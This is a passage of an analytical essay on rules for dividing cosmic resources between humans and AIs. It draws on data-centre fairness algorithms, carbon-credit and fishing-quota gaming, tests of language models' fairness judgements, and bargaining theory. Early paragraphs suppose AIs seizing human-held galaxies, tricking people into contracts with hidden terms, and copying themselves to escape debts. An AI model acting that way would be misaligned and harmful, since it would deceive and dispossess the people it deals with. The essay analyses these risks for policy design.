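Dividing the cosmos makes it harder to argue that trade would keep the peace between humans and AIs. In the numerical example, a surprise attack has a payoff of 4 because the amount to seize is limited. If humans held billions of galaxies, an AI could gain far more by seizing them than by trading. Salib and Goldstein expect trade to stay valuable for a long time because of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI can produce 100 units of research or 10 of gardening in an hour, while Ben can produce one unit of either. The AI gives up 10 units of research for each unit of gardening it produces,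 so it gains by hiring Ben to garden for anything less than that.

But LawAI acknowledges that this can break down when AIs need the same scarce inputs that keep humans alive, or when communicating with humans takes more resources than their work is worth. Energy is one such input, and one of the main things a cosmic rule would divide. If the energy that Ben lives on could run a better gardener, an AI might prefer to have the energy.

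Lermen's *On Owning Galaxies* raises two further problems. AIs might find it useful to respect one another's property but not that of humans. Even if they obeyed the law, they might persuade people to sign everything away in valid contracts. Courts can set aside a contract for fraud, but a judge might be no better than Ben at spotting what a superintelligent system had hidden in one.

AIs might also come to own nearly everything without cheating anyone. *Dos Capital* points out that the forecast that people who invest wisely will end up owning galaxies assumes humans will remain the main holders of capital and will invest sensibly even though machines outthink them. If AIs could own capital, neither assumption would be safe. If AIs began with 1 percent of all wealth and earned 20 percent a year while humans earned 10 percent on the rest, AIs would own more than half after about 53 years,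 assuming everyone reinvested all their earnings.

Letting AIs own property would also raise the problem of copies again. LawAI recognizes that the law would have to tell individual AI rightsholders apart. An AI that owed Ben money could give its assets to a copy and delete itself. A rule that treats copies as one claimant would therefore have to make them share debts as well as property.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends starting early on the rights of digital beings and on the legal framework for property in space. Drafters would do well to settle the two together, because a pool of everything rival except persons and their labour would include the computers that digital minds run on. Unless those minds count as persons, the rule will divide their hardware between Ana and Ben.

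## What do allocation rules already in use show?

Data centres already use software to divide computing hardware among rival users. The users want processors and memory in different proportions, so it is hard to say what an equal share would be. *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness* (Parkes, Procaccia and Shah, 2015) reports that two widely used systems, Hadoop and Dryad, avoided this question by packing fixed amounts of each resource into identical "slots" and counting the slots. A user who needed mostly memory then received processors that stood idle.

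### A rule that machines carry out

In *Dominant Resource Fairness* (2011), Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues proposed a rule that takes account of these differences. They rejected a simpler rule, which adds each user's percentage of the processors to their percentage of the memory and makes the totals equal, because it can give a user less than an even split would. In their example, a cluster has 70 processors and 70 gigabytes of memory. Each of Ana's tasks needs 2 processors and 2 gigabytes, and each of Ben's needs 1 processor and 2 gigabytes. Under the simpler rule, Ana runs 15 tasks and Ben runs 20, which leaves Ana with 43 percent of each resource instead of the half she would get from an even split. The flaw is that the rule uses a fixed exchange rate, under which one percent of the processors is worth one percent of the memory even though only the memory runs out.

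Dominant resource fairness needs no exchange rate between resources. The software calculates what fraction of the total supply of each resource one of a user's tasks takes. The resource with the largest fraction is that user's dominant resource. The software then gives every user the same fraction of their dominant resource and makes that fraction as large as possible.

Take a cluster with 9 processors and 18 gigabytes. Ana's tasks now need 1 processor and 4 gigabytes each, and Ben's need 3 processors and 1 gigabyte. One of Ana's tasks takes 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory, so her dominant resource is memory. One of Ben's takes 1/3 of the processors and 1/18 of the memory, so his is processors. If Ana runs y tasks and Ben runs z, equal dominant shares require

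2y/9 = z/3,

which means that y is 1.5z. Together they use y + 3z = 4.5z processors, and since there are only 9, z can be at most 2. Ana therefore runs three tasks on 3 processors and 12 gigabytes, and Ben runs two on 6 processors and 2 gigabytes. Each has two thirds of their dominant resource. Four gigabytes are left over, but neither can use them without more processors. Had they split everything in half, Ana could have run only 2.25 tasks and Ben 1.5.

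Parkes and colleagues give a general formula. Divide the fractions that user i's task takes by the largest of them, and call the result for resource r d_ir. The common dominant share is then

x = 1 / max_r (Σ_i d_ir).

In the example, the sum is 1/2 + 1 for processors and 1 + 1/6 for memory. The larger sum is 3/2, so x is 2/3.

Ghodsi and colleagues proved that everyone does at least as well under this rule as with an equal split of every resource, and that the division is envy-free. The division is also efficient, so no other division could help one user without hurting another. Users can't gain by misstating what their tasks need, whereas they sometimes can in an equal-budget auction. If Ben claimed that each of his tasks needed 6 gigabytes, the common share would fall to one half and he could run only 1.5 tasks.

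Data-centre users do cheat, so it matters whether an allocation rule resists lying. Ghodsi and colleagues describe a cloud provider that set separate quotas for two kinds of task, map and reduce. Some users found the map quota too low, so they rewrote their map tasks to run in the reduce slots. A search company gave dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy, for example 80 percent of the time, and users ran useless loops to raise that figure.

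### What the proofs assume

The proofs assume that each user needs resources in fixed proportions. That is reasonable for a program, which can't replace missing memory with extra processors, and an operator can check the proportions by watching the program run. Ana has no fixed proportions to report, because with less sunlight she might burn more hydrogen or think more slowly.

Some of the guarantees fail even inside data centres. The proofs assume that a user can run a fraction of a task, but real tasks are often useless without all their resources. Parkes and colleagues prove that with such tasks, no rule can resist lying, waste nothing and still give everyone at least what an equal split would. *Precomputed Dominant Resource Fairness* (Metin, 2025) describes a strategy by which users who inflate their demands get more than a fair share. *Incentives in Dominant Resource Fair Allocation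 under Dynamic Demands* (Fikioris, Agarwal and Tardos, 2021) studies a version that takes past allocations into account when needs change, and finds that users can sometimes gain by lying. With a single resource, the gain is at most 50 percent, and a user has to know what everyone will want later to find a profitable lie, though a superintelligent adviser might predict it.

The rule also takes the list of users as given. If Ana registers a second account in the cluster with 9 processors, the software treats her as two people. The common share falls to 6/13, but she receives it twice. She now runs 4.2 tasks instead of 3, and Ben runs 1.4 instead of 2. She has told the truth about every task, so the proof that users can't gain by lying doesn't protect Ben. A company can tie accounts to paying customers, but a superintelligent system's allocation rule would need a definition of a person, which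 copying makes very difficult to write.

The list of resources has to be closed as well. Suppose the cluster also contains four graphics chips, and each of Ben's tasks needs two of them. If the chips are not on the list, the division stays the same and Ben's two tasks use all four. If the operator adds the chips to the list, they become Ben's dominant resource, because one task takes half of them. The rule then gives Ana 3.9 tasks and Ben 1.7. Ben loses part of a task because the operator listed a resource he was already using, even though the equipment has not changed.

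Adding more of a listed resource can also leave someone worse off. If the operator doubles the memory to 36 gigabytes, each of Ana's tasks takes 1/9 of it, and the common share falls from two thirds to one half. Ana can then run 4.5 tasks, but the number Ben can run falls from 2 to 1.5. Ghodsi and colleagues say that no rule can prevent such losses if it also wastes nothing and guarantees everyone at least as good a result as an equal split. A rule for dividing space would face the same problem whenever a discovery enlarged the pool, and someone in Ben's position would have good reason to oppose the discovery.

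A longer list of resources also increases how much total use these guarantees can sacrifice. *The Price of Strategyproofness in Fair Multi-Resource Allocation for Cloud Computing* (Lou and Luo, 2026) adds up the fractions of their dominant resources that users can use. It compares this total with the highest one possible in an envy-free division that gives everyone at least the benefit of an equal split. With two resources and n users, a more elaborate rule can resist lying and still get within a factor of 1 + 1/n of that highest total. With three or more resources, any rule that resists lying and guarantees the benefit of an equal split can fall short by a factor as large as the number of resources. For 50 resources, the worst case is a loss of about 98 percent. Real data centres may lose far less, but a civilization would have far more than 50 kinds of resource.

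### Paying factories to destroy a waste gas

Climate agreements do set an exchange rate, by converting other greenhouse gases into tonnes of carbon dioxide. The usual rate for a gas compares how much heat one tonne of it traps over H years with how much a tonne of carbon dioxide traps over the same period:

weight(H) = ∫₀ᴴ F_gas(t) dt / ∫₀ᴴ F_CO₂(t) dt.

F(t) is the rate at which what remains of the tonne after t years traps heat. Methane's weight falls from about 80 over 20 years to about 28 over 100 years, because most of it breaks down within a couple of decades while much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air far longer. If Ana holds a permit for 280 tonnes of carbon dioxide, she may emit 10 tonnes of methane instead under the 100-year weight, but only 3.5 tonnes under the 20-year weight. Atmospheric physics determines the weight for any given period, but the choice of period depends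 on how much people care about warming soon compared with warming later.

Even a sensible weight can have bad results when people can earn money from it. The Clean Development Mechanism, set up under the Kyoto Protocol, let projects in developing countries earn credits for cutting emissions. Industrialized countries could buy these credits and count them towards their targets. One source of credits was HFC-23, a waste gas from making the refrigerant HCFC-22. The scheme gave HFC-23 a weight of 11,700, so a factory earned 11,700 credits for each tonne it destroyed.

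Eco-Business' *Is the Clean Development Mechanism adding to the production of pollutants?* put the cost of destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from refrigerant production, at about 22 cents per credit and the possible income at up to $16 per credit. Destroying one tonne would then cost about $2,600 and bring in as much as $187,000. If a factory making 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year ran its process so that HFC-23 amounted to 3 percent of that instead of 2 percent, it would produce an extra 100 tonnes of the gas, worth up to $18.7 million in credits. At the time, 19 HFC-23 projects accounted for half of all Clean Development Mechanism credits.

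As one would expect, plants produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they couldn't earn credits for destroying it, according to data from the registered projects in *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011). EIA (2010), a response by environmental campaigners to a World Bank defence of the scheme, pointed out that several plants' yearly output of refrigerant matched the amount eligible for credits. Their output had been lower or more variable before the credits were available. The scheme's safeguards were mainly intended to establish how much gas each plant would have emitted anyway, but Calel (2011), a comment on Schneider's article with the same title, judged that they had failed.

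The scheme's effect on the climate is less certain than its effect on the factories. Its cautious rules left some real reductions without credit, and these may have been nearly as large as the false reductions that received credit.

The weight of 11,700 was a reasonable estimate, and the factories did destroy the gas. But the scheme paid for each tonne destroyed, although its purpose was to reduce the amount of gas in the air. Factories could therefore earn more by making extra gas and destroying it, which did not serve that purpose. Compensating digital minds for wasteful hardware would similarly encourage them to make their hardware more wasteful.

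### Weighing fish at the dock

Many countries limit fishing with tradable quotas, which let holders land a certain weight of one kind of fish. A kilogram of small cod uses as much quota as a kilogram of large cod, although buyers may pay much less for it. Suppose small cod sells for $2 a kilogram, large cod for $4, and unused quota for $2.50. If Ana lands a kilogram of small cod, she uses $2.50 worth of quota to earn $2. If throwing the fish overboard costs her nothing, she is 50 cents better off doing that and keeping the quota, which she can then use for large cod. Fishery economists call this highgrading. The discarded fish usually die, but their weight isn't counted against the quota.

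Measured effects can be fairly small. *Highgrading in Quota-Regulated Fisheries* (Kristofersson and Rickertsen, 2007) modelled the choices of Icelandic cod boats and estimated that discards amounted to 4.7 percent of landings for gillnet boats and 2.7 percent for longline boats, which is similar to official biological estimates. The boats did highgrade, but the study found no evidence that the price of quota was the reason. In its model, boats highgrade because they have limited space for fish and their crews would rather fill it with valuable ones, so some of this discarding would happen without quotas. Iceland also bans discards, and the low figures suggest that a ban can work reasonably well.

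In New Zealand, reported discards rose by 46 percent after the government began putting cameras on fishing boats, according to RNZ's *Fishers more 'vigilant' with reporting after on-boat cameras introduced* (2024). By then 127 vessels had cameras. The number of fish species reported rose by 34 percent, and reported dolphin captures rose sevenfold. The head of the industry body Seafood New Zealand thought the changes were partly seasonal but mostly due to crews being more vigilant. Greenpeace called it "mass under-reporting". Both explanations imply that the earlier reports were too low. The 46 percent is a poor measure of highgrading because it covers all discards and reflects a change in reporting. The Ministry for Primary Industries has since used the better data to help set catch limits for stocks it knows little about.

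Regulators could count fish instead of weighing them, an option that Stoeven, Diekert and Quaas examine in *Should Fishing Quotas Be Measured in Terms of Numbers?* With a quota of 1,000 fish, Ana would have a strong reason to avoid young cod, because a one-kilogram fish would use as much quota as a five-kilogram one. That might protect the young fish if her nets let them escape, but if the nets caught them, she would have even more reason to throw them back dead.

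The problem with each of these units is what it leaves out. A quota on landed fish does not cover what happens at sea, much as the quota on map tasks did not cover map tasks running in reduce slots. A rule for allocating cosmic resources that counted only the energy claimants brought home would encourage them to use energy elsewhere.

### Who can change the measure?

The Clean Development Mechanism's executive board eventually corrected the scheme. A Swiss campaign group, Noe21, asked for a review of the HFC-23 method in 2007. The board suspended the method in 2010, after another group had submitted an analysis of the monitoring data and a United Nations panel had confirmed major loopholes, according to Carbon Market Watch (2011). The board could do this because factories got no credits unless it issued them. But three years is a long time to leave a known loophole open, and the factories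 could keep earning in the meantime.

Revision can also be routine. The Ministry for Primary Industries' *Proposed amendments to certain commercial fishing disposal reporting codes* (2026) would abolish two codes that crews use when they return fish to the sea and introduce two others. One of the new codes covers certain damaged fish, for which crews would still need quota, so they couldn't save quota by reporting a small cod as damaged. Nearly every measure needs this sort of revision, and a treaty that fixed its categories forever would prevent it.

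The people being measured also influence the revisions. New Zealand's government proposed a Fisheries Amendment Bill that would, according to a campaigner in Greenpeace's *Jones fails to force through Fisheries Amendment Bill before election* (2026), have prevented access to footage from the boats' cameras and made it almost impossible for the public to challenge bad decisions. After tens of thousands of submissions against the bill, Parliament postponed it until after the election. That account comes from the bill's opponents, but a rule for dividing space would face a similar risk. Owners would lobby to revise the measure in favour of what they already held, while forbidding revision would let whoever found the first loophole keep the gains.

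### Asking language models what is fair

Drafters might hope to avoid fixed measures by asking an AI for a fair division in each case. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro in this role, using ten problems from an earlier experiment with human volunteers. The task in each problem is to find the fairest way to divide several indivisible goods, and in some problems money, among a few people, given how much each person values each good. The researchers gave every problem to every model 100 times and compared the answers with the volunteers'.

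One problem has three people, three goods and 5 units of money:

| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Second person | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Third person | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If each person receives the good that has the same number as they do, the values are 45, 40 and 45. Giving the money to the second person brings everyone to 45, but the third person would rather have the first person's good, which is worth 50 to them. Giving the money to the third person instead removes all envy but makes the totals unequal, at 45, 40 and 50. So the division that gives everyone equal value is not the envy-free one.

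The human volunteers chose equal totals in 55.1 percent of their answers. GPT-4o did so in 8 percent and Gemini in 2 percent, while Claude and Llama never did. In a problem without money, people chose the only division that gave everyone the same value in 32.6 percent of their answers. GPT-4o chose it once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did. Across all the problems, the models more often chose efficient divisions, even when the totals were very unequal.

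How the question was asked made a large difference. Hosseini and Khanna also gave the models a menu of four or five divisions and asked them to pick the fairest. GPT-4o then chose the equal one more than 60 percent of the time in each of five problems, and Claude did so more than 70 percent of the time in all but one. Gemini and Llama still almost never chose it. Changing the order in which a prompt listed the people or goods could also affect the answers. That alone would disqualify a model as an allocator, because Ben's share shouldn't depend on whether he is listed before or after Ana.

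Some of these failures were mistakes in reasoning. The models often handed out goods one at a time to whoever valued them most, compared numbers wrongly or misapplied the definition of a fairness rule. Telling GPT-4o that it cared about minimizing inequality produced the intended result only about 17 percent of the time, and the other models did worse.

All four models date from 2024, and systems in 2026 reason far better, so they probably make fewer mistakes of this kind. It is less clear what they would choose if they understood the problem perfectly. In the example with three people, even a system that reasons flawlessly has to decide whether equal totals matter more than the absence of envy. The volunteers disagreed about this, with 12.7 percent of their answers giving the money to the third person, so an AI trained to imitate people would also need to be told which people to imitate.

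### Where the comparison with a superintelligent system breaks down

Data centres and carbon markets each have an authority that can withhold what it distributes. A data centre operator can close a user's second account, and a carbon credit is worthless until the board issues it. Whoever reaches a galaxy can use it, even without legal title, so a body that divides galaxies needs much more power over the claimants to correct a mistake.

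These rules are also used repeatedly, which makes abuses easier to find. Schneider could compare periods when factories earned credits with periods when the same factories didn't. A single division of the cosmos would allow no such comparison. Iceland can tolerate some wasted cod because the stock may recover and the regulator can adjust next year's quota, but nobody could restore a star burned under a bad definition.

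A superintelligent system would be better than human regulators at catching cheating that depends on hiding facts, because it could watch every boat and might estimate quite accurately how much HFC-23 a factory would have produced without the credits. It would have less of an advantage with users who openly rewrite a map task to fit a reduce slot, because they satisfy the rule as written. To stop them, the system would have to enforce the rule's purpose over its wording. Ana and Ben could then no longer check their shares by reading the rule, and would have to trust the system's judgement of what the drafters had meant.

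## Could the rule divide something other than resources?

If claimants have to trust the system to work out what the drafters meant, the drafters might as well drop the list of goods and tell the system to serve the claimants' aims directly. Ana and Ben would then divide influence over a single plan for everything. Other proposals guarantee everyone enough to live well, pool resources for something everyone values, or leave the whole question to the system.

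### Shares of influence over one plan

Suppose Ana's and Ben's utility functions, U_A and U_B, give a number to every plan the system could carry out. The system could choose the plan with the highest value of

w_A × U_A + w_B × U_B,

where the weights w_A and w_B add up to 1. Each person's share is their weight. Nobody has to decide whether uranium is a resource, because the system only needs to know how much Ana and Ben would like the results of using it.

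A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports this formula. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) states it for an agent that acts for several people with the same beliefs about what each plan would lead to. Under that condition, any efficient plan maximizes a weighted sum of their expected utilities, with fixed weights. We can see why by plotting each plan as a point, with Ana's expected utility on one axis and Ben's on the other. The system can also toss a weighted coin between two plans, which makes every point on the line between them available, so the region of available points has no dents. At any point on the region's upper right edge, a straight line can therefore touch the region without cutting into it, and the slope of that line gives the ratio of the weights.

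Every decision must use the same weights. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, proves this for agents in distant parts of the universe who cannot communicate but serve one another's aims. Suppose one system can give Ana 3 or Ben 4, and a distant one can give Ana 4 or Ben 3. If the first counts Ana double and the second counts Ben double, Ana and Ben get 3 each. If both systems use equal weights, they get 4 each. Every probe would therefore need to carry the same weights.

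The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be. A plan that gives Ana all the weight and ignores Ben is also efficient.

### When claimants disagree about the facts

Fixed weights stop being efficient when people hold different beliefs. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) imagines a robot that will divide a cake between two people, here called Ana and Ben. Each gets 30 units of utility from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Ana thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors and a 10 percent chance that it will look green, and Ben thinks the reverse.

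If the robot always halves the cake, Ana and Ben each get 20. If it gives the whole cake to Ana when it sees red and to Ben when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. No robot with fixed weights can match that, because it always halves the cake if Ana's weight is between one third and two thirds, and always favours the same person if her weight is outside that range.

Critch proves that the weights in an efficient plan must change as the system makes observations. After the observations o, the effective weights are proportional to

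w_A × P_A(o) and w_B × P_B(o),

where P_A(o) is the probability that Ana's beliefs gave to those observations, given what the system had done. If the weights start out equal and the cake looks red, they become 0.45 and 0.05, so Ana has 90 percent of the influence and gets the cake.

Over a long period, these bets can give one person almost all the influence. Suppose Ana and Ben start with equal weight and the system makes ten independent observations. Ana had given each result a probability of 60 percent, and Ben had given it 40 percent. Her weight relative to his grows by a factor of 1.5 each time. After ten observations she has more than 98 percent of the influence, although her forecasts were only moderately better than his.

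Given their own beliefs, both would have been right to accept this arrangement. But Ben's children would inherit almost no influence because their father was a poor forecaster, so drafters who want lasting equality should probably limit such bets and accept some loss of efficiency. The problem may also be smaller than the theorem suggests, because Critch assumes that Ana and Ben know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If their advisers can bring them to the same beliefs, the weights never change.

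### Choosing a scale

The arbitrary scale of utility functions is also a problem for equal weights. In the earlier auction, Ana valued the sunlight at 80 and the galaxies at 20, while Ben valued them at 60 and 40. With equal weights, the system gives Ana the sunlight and Ben the galaxies. But Ben gets both if he doubles his numbers to 120 and 80, and Ana gets both if he instead divides his original numbers by 3.

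*Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) describes how maximizing total utility favours whoever has the most magnified utility function, while trying to raise the lowest utility favours whoever has scaled theirs down. The usual remedy is normalization, which puts every utility function on a common scale.

One version sets each person's worst option at 0 and best option at 1, which equalizes the range. Another divides each person's numbers by the numbers' standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread around their average, so everyone's numbers have the same variance. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues that equal variance is the most plausible way to give everyone an equal say.

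The two methods can choose different plans. Suppose Ana wants a certain galaxy left alone and Ben wants to settle it:

| Plan | Ana | Ben | Total with equal ranges | Total with equal variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it untouched | 10 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.38 |
| Settle it around a small reserve | 1 | 10 | 1.1 | 2.24 |
| Settle all of it | 0 | 10 | 1.0 | 2.00 |
| Burn it for fuel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

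Scaling Ana's and Ben's numbers to have equal ranges leads to the small reserve. Scaling them to have equal variances instead leaves the galaxy untouched, because Ana cares almost entirely about one plan. Her numbers therefore have a smaller standard deviation than Ben's, and dividing her numbers by it gives her more say over that plan.

Ben can reverse this result by proposing a fifth plan, which is to leave the galaxy untouched but put a small beacon beside it. Suppose neither of them cares about the beacon, so Ana gives this plan 10 and Ben gives it 0. The spread of Ana's numbers grows and the spread of Ben's shrinks slightly. The two untouched plans now score 2.11 and the small reserve scores 2.25, so Ben wins by adding a plan that he dislikes and the system doesn't choose.

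*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), which treats ethical theories, rather than people, as the voters, found that variance normalization can depend on irrelevant options in this way. It also found that earlier work had not specified which variance to equalize when an agent makes a series of decisions. Its own method averages the variance over time.

Equal ranges are immune to the beacon trick, but one terrible option can distort them. If somebody adds a plan so full of suffering that Ana rates it at −90, her range grows from 10 to 100, and her say over the other plans falls to a tenth. Better statistics can't fully remove the problem. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a normalization that is efficient and avoids making one person a dictator can't be independent of irrelevant options or immune to lying.

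Treutlein also objects that variance normalization can leave someone worse off than they would be with no agreement. If Ana and Ben tossed a coin for control of the galaxy, Ben could expect 5. In the original table, equalizing the variances gives him 0, so he would have good reason to refuse the arrangement.

### Bargaining from a fallback

The mathematician John Nash's bargaining solution gives the same answer whatever scale people use. It starts from a fallback, the outcome if nobody agrees, and chooses the division that maximizes

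(U_A − d_A) × (U_B − d_B),

where d_A and d_B are what the fallback is worth to Ana and Ben. If Ben doubles all his numbers, he doubles this product for every division, so the best division stays the same.

The fallback has a large effect, however. These are the results for the sunlight and the ten galaxies. Ben gets all the galaxies in each case, along with whatever sunlight Ana doesn't get:

| Fallback | Ana's part of the sunlight | Worth to Ana | Worth to Ben |
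|---|---|---|---|
| Neither gets anything | 83% | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Each gets half of everything | 73% | 58.3 | 56.3 |
| Ben takes the sunlight, Ana the galaxies | 46% | 36.7 | 72.5 |

The first row gives the same division as the equal-budget auction. In the second row, the fallback is "half of everything", the phrase the drafters were trying to avoid defining. In the third row, Ben does well because he could seize the sunlight if the talks failed.

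People could also dispute the formula. Treutlein compares Nash's solution with one by Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, which gives everyone the same fraction of the most they could have gained. If Ana and Ben get nothing when they fail to agree, this second solution gives them 57.1 each. Treutlein thinks Nash's solution might be what people would expect each other to choose. But he finds that it can be unstable in larger groups, because some members might do better by leaving and making their own agreement.

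If claimants can influence the fallback, they have a reason to make it worse for others. Treutlein shows that when people choose threats to strengthen their position, the resulting bargain can leave someone worse off than if everyone had simply pursued their own aims. Critch adds that people may exaggerate how well they would do without an agreement.

A random fallback seems fairer but can be disastrous. A note in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* credits Thomas Cederborg with the following problem. Suppose that if talks fail, a randomly chosen person rules everyone. One person in a hundred sincerely wants to create a hell for everybody else, and this hell is 100 times as bad as a heaven would be good. Even if all the other possible rulers would create a heaven, an ordinary person's expected result is

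0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01.

That is worse than nothing, so ordinary people would be better off letting the one percent have every resource in exchange for not being harmed.

Dividing influence removes the need to compare a tonne of uranium with a tonne of gravel, but drafters must then choose either a fallback for when claimants disagree or a scale and a list of plans. A fallback in which nobody gets anything is probably the best choice, since it requires no inventory and doesn't reward anyone for being able to seize things. Claimants would still have to believe that the system would withhold everything if they disagreed.

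### Guaranteeing everyone enough

A guaranteed minimum is easier to define than an equal share, because the system only has to check whether Ben has enough food, shelter, medical care and energy, not whether his bundle is worth exactly as much as Ana's. The system could also measure what he can do instead of what he owns, as Sen recommended.

In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler gives a reason to think this would settle most conflicts. He assumes that utility grows with the logarithm of resources, so each doubling is worth the same amount. If AI makes a thousand times as many resources available, he argues, people will care much more about getting a substantial share than about getting 90 percent instead of 50.

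In a note, Drexler acknowledges a difficulty. With logarithmic utility, the difference in utility between getting 50 and 90 percent is ln 1.8, or about 0.59, however large the total is. He adds that real people would be far more eager to double their present income than to double an enormous windfall. But his conclusion doesn't depend on this assumption about people if trying to take 90 percent is risky, as he also expects.

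Suppose Ana and Ben each have half of what exists now, and the total is about to grow. Ana can accept half of the new total or try to take 90 percent. If she fails, she keeps only what she has today. The largest chance of failure she would accept depends on how she values resources:

| Growth in total resources | If utility is logarithmic | If utility is proportional to resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 59% | 71% |
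| 1,000 times | 8% | 44% |
| 1 million times | 4% | 44% |

Abundance makes Ana much more cautious if her utility is logarithmic. If she values every extra unit equally, she will still gamble at nearly even odds, however large the total grows.

Some aims do work like this, including the very long life at stake in *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*. People who care about the wider world may also have aims without limit. A commenter on the Arbital page agreed that growth would resolve conflicts among people who just want happy, normal lives. But many people want the world to go a certain way, and any such aim takes resources from others.

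Even a generous minimum would leave almost everything undivided. A thousand times the power that humanity uses today is about one part in 19 billion of the Sun's output. A rule that guarantees only this minimum wouldn't prevent a fight over the rest. Owners of the rest might also endanger the minimum. A commenter on the LessWrong essay warned that wealthy people can use their wealth to get laws passed that gradually take more from the poor.

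The meaning of "enough" may change too. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* observes that poor people in rich countries rarely die of famine or plague now, but still die of untreated illness or homelessness. Removing some threats exposed others, so a minimum written today would probably miss some future threats. According to *Introducing Plan A*, *Plan A* ties its citizens' dividend to computing power because the prices of most other goods are falling so fast. This is a sensible way to keep the payment meaningful, but it again requires choosing a unit.

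Drexler recognizes that some people want status or power over others, and considers the desire for power a real problem. He thinks good defences could keep people safe even if their neighbours owned far more. If he is right, a guaranteed minimum with strong physical protection would be enough for claimants who want comfort and security, but not for those whose aims are unlimited.

### Funding what everyone values

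Aims that never saturate are less of a problem if people share some of them. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each owner can use the galaxy to run simulations of themselves or to create something everyone values, such as flourishing civilizations. Per unit of resources, each owner values simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as the shared good, and places almost no value on simulations of other people.

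If each owner runs simulations, each gets a value of 1. If they all fund the shared good, each gets a thousandth as much value per galaxy but from a million galaxies:

1,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 1,000.

So everyone is a thousand times better off, although nobody has become less selfish. In general, pooling is worthwhile when the number of contributors is larger than the ratio by which they prefer their private good.

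However, everyone has a reason to leave contributing to the others. If Ana keeps her galaxy for simulations while the other 999,999 contribute, she gets 1 from the simulations and 999.999 from the shared good. Her total is 1,000.999, slightly more than if she had contributed too. If everybody reasons this way, they all end up with 1.

Voluntary contracts don't easily solve this. If a contract takes effect only when everyone signs, one stubborn or confused person can block it. If only 90 percent must sign, Ana may hope to be among the 10 percent who don't pay. She could even alter her own mind so that she no longer values the shared good, and nobody would expect her to pay for it. Forethought therefore prefers governments that can tax people and spend the money on goods they vote for.

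Forethought also works through a more detailed case with 10 billion people and $100 trillion. A person's utility is

√x + 0.025y + 5 × 10⁻¹² g,

where x is their spending on personal goods such as food, y is their spending on simulations of themselves, and g is everyone's total spending on the shared good.

| Who controls the money | Personal goods | Simulations | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
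| 10 billion people who don't coordinate | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people who coordinate | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Without coordination, each person spends $400 on personal goods, because beyond that, a dollar does more for them in simulations. With coordination, everyone gives up a dollar together, which puts $10 billion into the shared good and is worth 0.05 to each person. That is twice what a dollar of simulations is worth, so they stop running simulations and cut their personal spending to $100.

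These results depend on people valuing both simulations and the shared good in proportion to how much of each there is. Forethought notes that many people today seem to give a fixed fraction of their income to causes they care about, however much good each dollar does. Making the shared good cheaper wouldn't change how much they spend on it. Forethought also considers people who want a fixed amount of private goods before anything else. In that case, a single ruler might fund more of the shared good than a coordinated population would, because only one person's private wants have to be met first.

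People also need to agree on what is good. A nationalist who values a national project 100 times as much as a universal one will get more from pooling with a billion compatriots than with all 10 billion people. Forethought worries that large groups might fund something harmful, such as excessive punishment, or something worthless, such as leaving large parts of space as nature preserves. Ana's forest would count as worthless by that standard, and she would probably disagree.

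Forethought's first example also begins after a division, since everyone already owns a galaxy. If the owners all want to pool everything, that division matters less because they all give up their galaxies. The drafters would then have to define the shared good, decide who votes on it and stop people from keeping resources back. If only part of the total goes into the pool, the tax collector also has to measure what people have, so the drafters again have to choose a unit.

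### Asking the system

Hubinger's preferred answer was to ask an aligned superintelligence. *Plan A* partly adopts this approach. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the plan's superintelligent systems solve whichever philosophical problems have solutions and then plan humanity's future in consultation with human governments. *Plan A*'s epilogue still describes tradable claims, so the plan doesn't leave every decision to these systems.

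*Introducing Plan A* also guesses how the earlier, less powerful AIs would settle disagreements about values. Each country might give its AIs its own values or let companies and individuals choose them, and the AIs would then bargain in ways humans couldn't follow. They would need a fallback in case they couldn't agree, and the countries with the most computing power might have the best one.

The most developed proposal for what to ask the system is coherent extrapolated volition. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces it with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his words without helping him. The AI would instead follow the wishes Fred would have if he knew more and were more the person he wished to be. For humanity as a whole, it would act where people's extrapolated wishes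 agree.

Yudkowsky would require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that our distant descendants will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but a good reason not to destroy the cheesecakes that exist. The same caution would favour preserving galaxies until people's wishes became clearer.

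The method helps less when people's wishes conflict. The Arbital page suggests that the AI should stop people from being killed, which nearly everyone would want, and let them choose their own pizza toppings. Ana and Ben can each choose a different pizza, but they can't both have the nearest large galaxy. If they both still want it after perfect reflection, more knowledge won't determine how to divide it. For two people who can't agree on a drink, Arbital suggests finding one that the first likes and the second doesn't mind, and tossing a coin to decide who gets their way. This is fair enough for drinks and might be fair for galaxies too, but it is itself an allocation rule that the drafters would have had to write.

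The proposal also depends on comparing how strongly people want things. According to Yudkowsky, a strong and clear wish held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60 percent. The system therefore needs a common scale for different people's wishes, which raises the normalization problem again.

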